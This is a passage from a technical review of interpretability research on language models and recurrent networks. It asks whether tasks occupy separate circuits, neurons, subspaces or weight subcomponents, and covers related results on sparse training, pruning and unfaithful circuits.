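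The size of the unit explains part of this difference, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds a similar contrast between components and neurons within the same models. But Hanna and colleagues use "neuron" for an entry in the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, while the other two studies use it for a unit inside an MLP block.

The number of units that researchers keep also matters. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of top neurons:

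| Neurons kept for each task | Chance overlap | Within domains | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

Pairs of tasks from the same domain overlap over five times as much as other pairs in the first row, but only 1.4 times as much in the last. Chance explains only part of this convergence. The neurons with the strongest effects are more specialised than the many weaker ones, which serve a wider range of tasks. The ablations followed the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss across domains was 1.2% with the smallest sets and 16.6% with the largest. A researcher can therefore make a model look more or less modular by moving the threshold.

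Researchers also combine examples in different ways. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task, so a neuron with a large effect on only a third of them could be selected. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* requires a unit to appear in the circuits of at least half the examples, which would exclude the same neuron. Han and colleagues could therefore find a clear separation between domains even if consistency within each task was very low, and they did not measure consistency.

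Studies also differ in how they corrupt the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* corrupts its science questions by reordering the answers, so the circuit explains how the model chooses the right letter and may leave out how it knows the science. This is consistent with the component-level overlap of 0.76 to 0.96 between the circuits for the two sets of science questions. The questions about colours have the same format, and their circuits overlap with those for the science questions by 0.46 to 0.86 when measured with relevance patching.

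Model size could matter too, because a larger model has more room for separate circuits. The strongest evidence that circuits separate by domain comes from models with at least 24 billion parameters, while the largest models in the other three studies have 4 or 8 billion. Among the six large models, though, separation doesn't increase steadily with size. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap is 3.5 in the smallest, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 in the largest. No study has applied one method across the whole range of model sizes.

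Finally, a domain looks more unified if its tasks are nearly the same. Eight of the 20 formal reasoning tasks differ only in their pair of operations, length and notation, with two options for each. One of the eight, for example, is adding and subtracting three numbers written in words. Hanna and colleagues chose language tasks that test quite different skills, which makes a common network harder to find.

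Despite these differences, closely related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones in every study. Both neuron counts and tests of circuits made of edges separate grammar from arithmetic. In both studies that report what their circuits contain, MLP blocks recur across tasks. However, the amount of overlap and the exact components in a circuit depend heavily on the method. The case for a single language network is also weak, since it rests on moderate overlap between neurons and on low faithfulness scores.

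### Shared components and shared algorithms

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses its results to criticise earlier work on reuse. Merullo and colleagues, Lan and Barez, and *Circuit Compositions* had treated shared units as evidence that related tasks share an algorithm. But if addition and science questions also have most of their components in common, shared components alone can't be good evidence of a shared algorithm. A component might recur because every task needs it.

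This objection is strong against raw counts that include MLP blocks, but weaker against the comparison of IOI and Colored Objects, because Merullo and colleagues left MLP blocks out, found much less overlap with a third task, and confirmed the common mechanism by experiment. Hanna and colleagues provide further support, finding that in their larger models these two tasks and another object-tracking task overlap by more than twice the median for all pairs. Other pairs are the relevant comparison because nearly every pair exceeds the random level.

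Low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use different algorithms. Networks that add modulo 113 can run the same Fourier algorithm with different frequencies, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying could be interchangeable even when their connections differed. Kisako and colleagues note that, in their own results, a few shared edges with large effects could link two circuits that look almost separate.

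Cross-task faithfulness partly solves this problem by weighting units by their contribution. But it also rewards a circuit for leaving out units that work against the right answer, and it can overstate success if the test is too easy. Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so a model that should answer "2 * 5" got credit for "2". When they scored complete answers for four tasks in Qwen3-8B, most language circuits scored lower on parsing expressions than they had with first-token scoring.

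### Domains and single tasks

When Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons for one language task, the models lost an average of 20.4% of their accuracy on other language tasks. The corresponding loss among formal reasoning tasks was 32.0%. Because the damage spread to related tasks, these results support a boundary around each domain rather than around each task. The group did not compare these losses with the effect on the original task, which they left out because some damage there was certain.

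The specificity gap for neurons comes closer to testing single tasks, but it averages over all the other tasks, which can hide a related task whose circuit matters just as much. Suppose a task loses 60 points without its own circuit, 60 without a related task's circuit and 20 without each of four unrelated ones. The average loss from the other circuits is 28 points, so the gap is still large, at 32 points, even though the related circuit matters as much as the task's own. The easy and hard science questions may be such a pair. Their neuron circuits overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks in the study exceeds 0.19.

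## Finer units, and attempts to cut one task out

Two tasks usually look more separate when researchers compare neurons instead of whole components. Neurons may still be the wrong unit, because a network can store information along a direction that involves many of them. If each task has its own directions, no list of neurons can describe the boundary between the tasks. Researchers have looked for such boundaries in activations and in weights, and have trained models designed to make them easier to find. They have also tested whether a model can be cut down to one skill.

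### Separation by neurons, rotations and linear maps

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines three levels of separation between two tasks. At the strictest level, the tasks use different neurons. At the next, they use perpendicular subspaces, so a rotation of the activation space can give each task its own coordinates. At the loosest, the subspaces can meet at other angles, and the map that gives each task its own coordinates can be any invertible linear map.

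With two neurons, a 45-degree rotation puts each of the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier tanh example on its own axis. If task A's signal instead varies along (1, 0) and task B's along (1, 1), no rotation can do this, because rotations preserve angles and these directions aren't perpendicular. A more general linear map can still separate them. An A signal of size s and a B signal of size t together produce the activations (s + t, t), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers s.

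To test a map, the group applies it to the activations and divides the new coordinates into a block for A, a block for B and a residual. They set one block to zero at every time step, map the result back and let the network continue. They are looking for a double dissociation, in which removing each block harms its own task and spares the other:

score = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses,

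with negative values counted as zero. One set of recurrent networks receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that indicates which to report. The best linear maps gave these accuracies:

| Subspace removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the larger unintended loss is 3.6. The score is the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended loss, which is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the score could hardly exceed 0.37. Choosing neurons or rotating the space gave scores near zero in these networks.

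The main experiment uses the multi-task recurrent networks described earlier, whose clusters of units depend on the activation function. Softplus, unlike tanh, has no upper limit. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that should have little in common, responding opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Method of separation | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
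|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even the best assignment of neurons found by a search scored only 0.08. The two tasks are therefore partly separable in these networks, but not by neuron. Driscoll and colleagues had suspected this when they found that the clusters in tanh networks were patterns spread over many units.

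### What the search could find by construction

Part of the rise from 0.00 to 0.47 comes from the method itself. Every reordering of neurons is also a rotation, and every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation, which can't be worse than the best reordering. The group also starts each search for a linear map from a rotation already learned, and keeps whichever version does best on a rough measure of separation. The final score can still fall slightly, as it did in the softplus networks, because the final test uses new trials and a different measure.

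The loosest level is also easy to meet, because an invertible linear map can separate any two subspaces that share no direction. Two random 15-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost certainly share none.

The search can still fail. Saha and colleagues tried it on two pairs of tasks that share a computation. In the first pair, the network chooses the stronger stimulus with or without a delay. In the second, one task adds stimuli that the network must ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, no linear map scored above 0.052 on either pair. This makes sense for the first pair, because the delayed task requires everything that the immediate one does, so there may be no part that serves only the immediate task.

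In the motion and colour networks, maps learned from the real answers scored 0.261 on average, and maps learned from shuffled answers scored 0.010. Random maps that stretched the space equally scored 0.0009, but this is a weak test because a small random subspace probably contains little that either task needs. The shared-computation pairs are better evidence that the method does not always produce a boundary. Each map separates only two tasks, though, and the group leaves open whether the approach extends to more.

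### Syntax and semantics in language models

Saha and colleagues also report that syntax and semantics occupy separate subspaces in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They trained each map on 3,900 sentences, pairing every sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that has the same grammar but different words. For example, "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting" has the same structure as a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes. Training pulled paraphrases together in one subspace and sentences with matching grammar together in the other.

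The test used 627 new sentences. For each, the group checked which subspace was better at retrieving a sentence with the same grammar or the same meaning. A selectivity of 0 means that both subspaces do equally well, and 1 means that only the intended one succeeds. These are the results for the nearest neighbour in GPT-2 XL:

| Method of separation | Selectivity for syntax | Selectivity for semantics |
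|---|---|---|
| Choosing neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The order matches the recurrent networks, but the type of evidence differs. Although the paper's abstract describes the separation as found by ablation, the language experiment only retrieves similar sentences. Nobody tested whether removing the syntax subspace while the model was running would impair its grammar but leave its grasp of meaning intact.

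In the group's own work on motion and colour, a single direction in the networks predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77). Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which shows that a network can contain information along a direction without depending on it.

The retrieval test also measures the same property that the training rewarded, so it mainly shows that the maps work on new sentences. Paraphrases often share words, which makes meaning easier to match. In a vision model, a similar search with randomly shuffled labels stayed near chance, so the search probably needs some real structure in the activations to succeed. But a map can make that structure easy to read out even if the model never uses the two subspaces for separate computations. The language test also averaged activations over all the tokens of a sentence, while the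 model computes at each token.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Another approach is to keep neurons as the unit but choose them more carefully. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because they used the output of an MLP block instead of the activations inside it. The nonlinearity acts separately on each neuron inside the block, but not on each entry of the output, so training favors aligning features with the inner neurons.

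The group tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the model must prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units and tested them on 40 new pairs. Circuits of inner neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits of output entries.

The remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features closed when the group switched its scoring method from averaged gradients to relevance patching. About 200 neurons could then do the task almost perfectly with all others held at their average activity, and the rest of the model almost entirely failed without them. This count includes a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions.

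Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including neurons for Dallas, Texas, the idea of a capital and the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but adjusting the neurons for the idea of a state did not.

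These circuits are small, necessary and sufficient, but that doesn't show they are used for only one task. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, so it has other uses. The circuits are also less compact when measured by connections than by neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the group had to keep about a tenth of the possible connections to recover just over 80% of performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

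### Dividing the weights

Neurons and subspaces are ways to divide a model's activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides its weights, because they determine what the model does with its activations. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, required too much compute for language models. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, required less, but researchers had applied it to only one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed the attention and MLP weights of a complete small language model.

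Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent outputs a multiple of u proportional to its input's component along v. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at once. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the researchers remove the unimportant ones in any combination, fully or partly. This test is stricter than only removing them all together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so ordinary pruning could discard them. Removing either alone shifts the logit by 5, so both count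 as important under the stricter test.

The stochastic version tests random combinations. The new one, adversarial Parameter Decomposition, also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition could have used 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 (2%) mattered at each token. In further runs, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, the MLP substitutes that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace addition, produced more features whenever more were available. The number of subcomponents in use therefore seems to depend more on the model and less on the researchers' settings.

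The results also cast doubt on attention heads as units. In the model's second attention layer, one pair of subcomponents produces attention to the previous token across several heads. One of these is head 1, which most researchers would call a previous token head because it attends mostly to that token. When the group removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended to them strongly. A circuit that included only head 1 would therefore leave out part of the mechanism. The two subcomponents are also important at 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so they can hardly belong to only one task.

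The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The stricter rule also holds only against a limited search. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the average KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. The group argues that complete resistance would not be desirable, but a divergence this large means that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still greatly change the output when combined.

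Even at this finer scale, some subcomponents appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input pointed along v or against it. The method identifies what the model uses at one token, so isolating a task would also require finding the same subcomponents across many examples of that task.

### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

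The group wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could reach a target loss with every other unit held at its average value. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on code. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

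The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching mark.

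Another circuit predicts how many brackets should close a list. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long nested list would dilute the average and cause an error. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation applies beyond the pruned circuit.

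The sparse circuits still connect to the rest of the model. Four parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Six units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Some units represent the same concept throughout the training data, while others also help with different tasks, especially in the more complex circuits.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights have an understandable function of their own, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

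A sparse model requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the group has not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The group doesn't expect sparse models to match the most capable systems.

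Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps translating between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model more likely to write the other mark. A sparse model trained this way could help explain an existing dense one, but they call these results preliminary.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

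Searching for the smallest circuit that performs a task can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than those of a dense model. Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit for an unlearned task, continuing a sentence with "is" if it mentioned a male name and "when" if it mentioned a female one. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

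Pruning can also produce a circuit that solves a real task by a different method from the full model's. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that followed that rule and nearly always failed on same-gender sentences.

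Some units also changed their function after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, a head that had focused on the name in the full model attended equally to every token.

These tests were harsher than those by Gao and colleagues in one respect, because Drori set removed units to zero. Drori did this because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that using average values might have given more faithful ones. The results count against the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is useful.

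A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems when pruning their own graphs. In a large network, a search can choose deletions whose side effects cancel so as to produce the desired answer. The commenter suspected that recent circuits made of neurons might have the same problem, but had not checked. Drori expects circuits chosen by attribution scores to be more faithful because that method does not optimise the final answer directly. That expectation would favour the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, but it is also untested.

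Learned features can also misrepresent a mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. A circuit built from such features would predict the model's behaviour correctly but isolate the wrong computation.

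### Pruning a model down to one skill

If each skill had its own units, a researcher could keep one skill by deleting the units of all the others. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks. Each family has three simple tasks that each depend on three bits, and a combined task that depends on all nine. They wanted to keep the first family's combined task and remove the second's.

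They measured how much removing each hidden neuron changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep. They deleted the least important neurons first, then trained the network on that task for another 1,000 steps. That was too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to build on what remained.

The group removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first task. In many networks, a little training could then also restore some performance on the second task. In others, which differed in width or random seed, the second task could not be restored. Measurements of single neurons help explain why the second task could survive. Some neurons were important to nearly every task, including tasks in the other family, so keeping the first task meant keeping these neurons and, with them, part of the second task.

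Nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for putting a skill in neurons of its own. Michaud and colleagues therefore trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on the first combined task alone, with an added penalty:

penalty = λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights).

This penalty pulls on a neuron just as strongly when its weights are small. A neuron that contributes too little to the task therefore tends towards zero, while the useful ones remain. After this training, the networks had visibly fewer connections. The group could delete more neurons without losing the first task, and could not recover the second at any level of pruning. The penalty created a new boundary between the tasks by moving the wanted skill into fewer neurons while the network forgot the other.

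The results were less clear in a language model. The group pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code, deleting both MLP neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, and then trained the smaller model on Python. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. The penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance, and pruning and retraining without the penalty was more efficient.

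Deleting the units with the lowest estimated importance worked better at first than deleting random ones, but retraining removed almost all of the difference. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. By the time the model pruned by importance had regained the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. The researchers conclude that the model does not seem to have separate sets of Python and non-Python neurons, at least none that their method can identify.

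This is only weak evidence that the skill is spread out. The estimates of importance agreed fairly well with real ablations for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 between their logarithms), but hardly at all for residual dimensions (0.05), so much of the pruning guided by these estimates was close to random. Retraining could also have rebuilt what random pruning destroyed. The experiment shows how to make a smaller Python model, but the group did not test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills, so we don't know whether Python can be separated from them.

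### Side effects of removing or editing a part

Deleting or editing a unit also affects any other task that uses it. In the tanh recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues found neurons that varied more in one task, but removing them harmed the other task so much that the separation score was zero. Removing subspaces instead did less of this damage, but the tasks still relied on shared machinery. In the motion and colour networks, the residual belonged to neither task, but removing it lowered performance on each by about 15 percentage points.

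An edit can also affect other examples of the same task. In the Dallas question, some neurons prompt the model to name a capital. Arora and colleagues adjusted the most influential of these on 50 similar questions, and in most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the name of the state. Someone who edited this neuron to change the answer about Dallas would therefore risk changing the answers about many other cities.

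Removing one task's units can affect other tasks even when the tasks share no units. Transformers rescale the residual stream according to its overall size before each block and before the final output. Deleting units usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies every signal that is left. Drori found that this helped small circuits succeed by turning a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

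Finer units may still allow more precise edits. Bushnaq and colleagues used their subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of their small, four-layer model that predicts emotions, and report that the change was predictable. They present this as a proof of concept.
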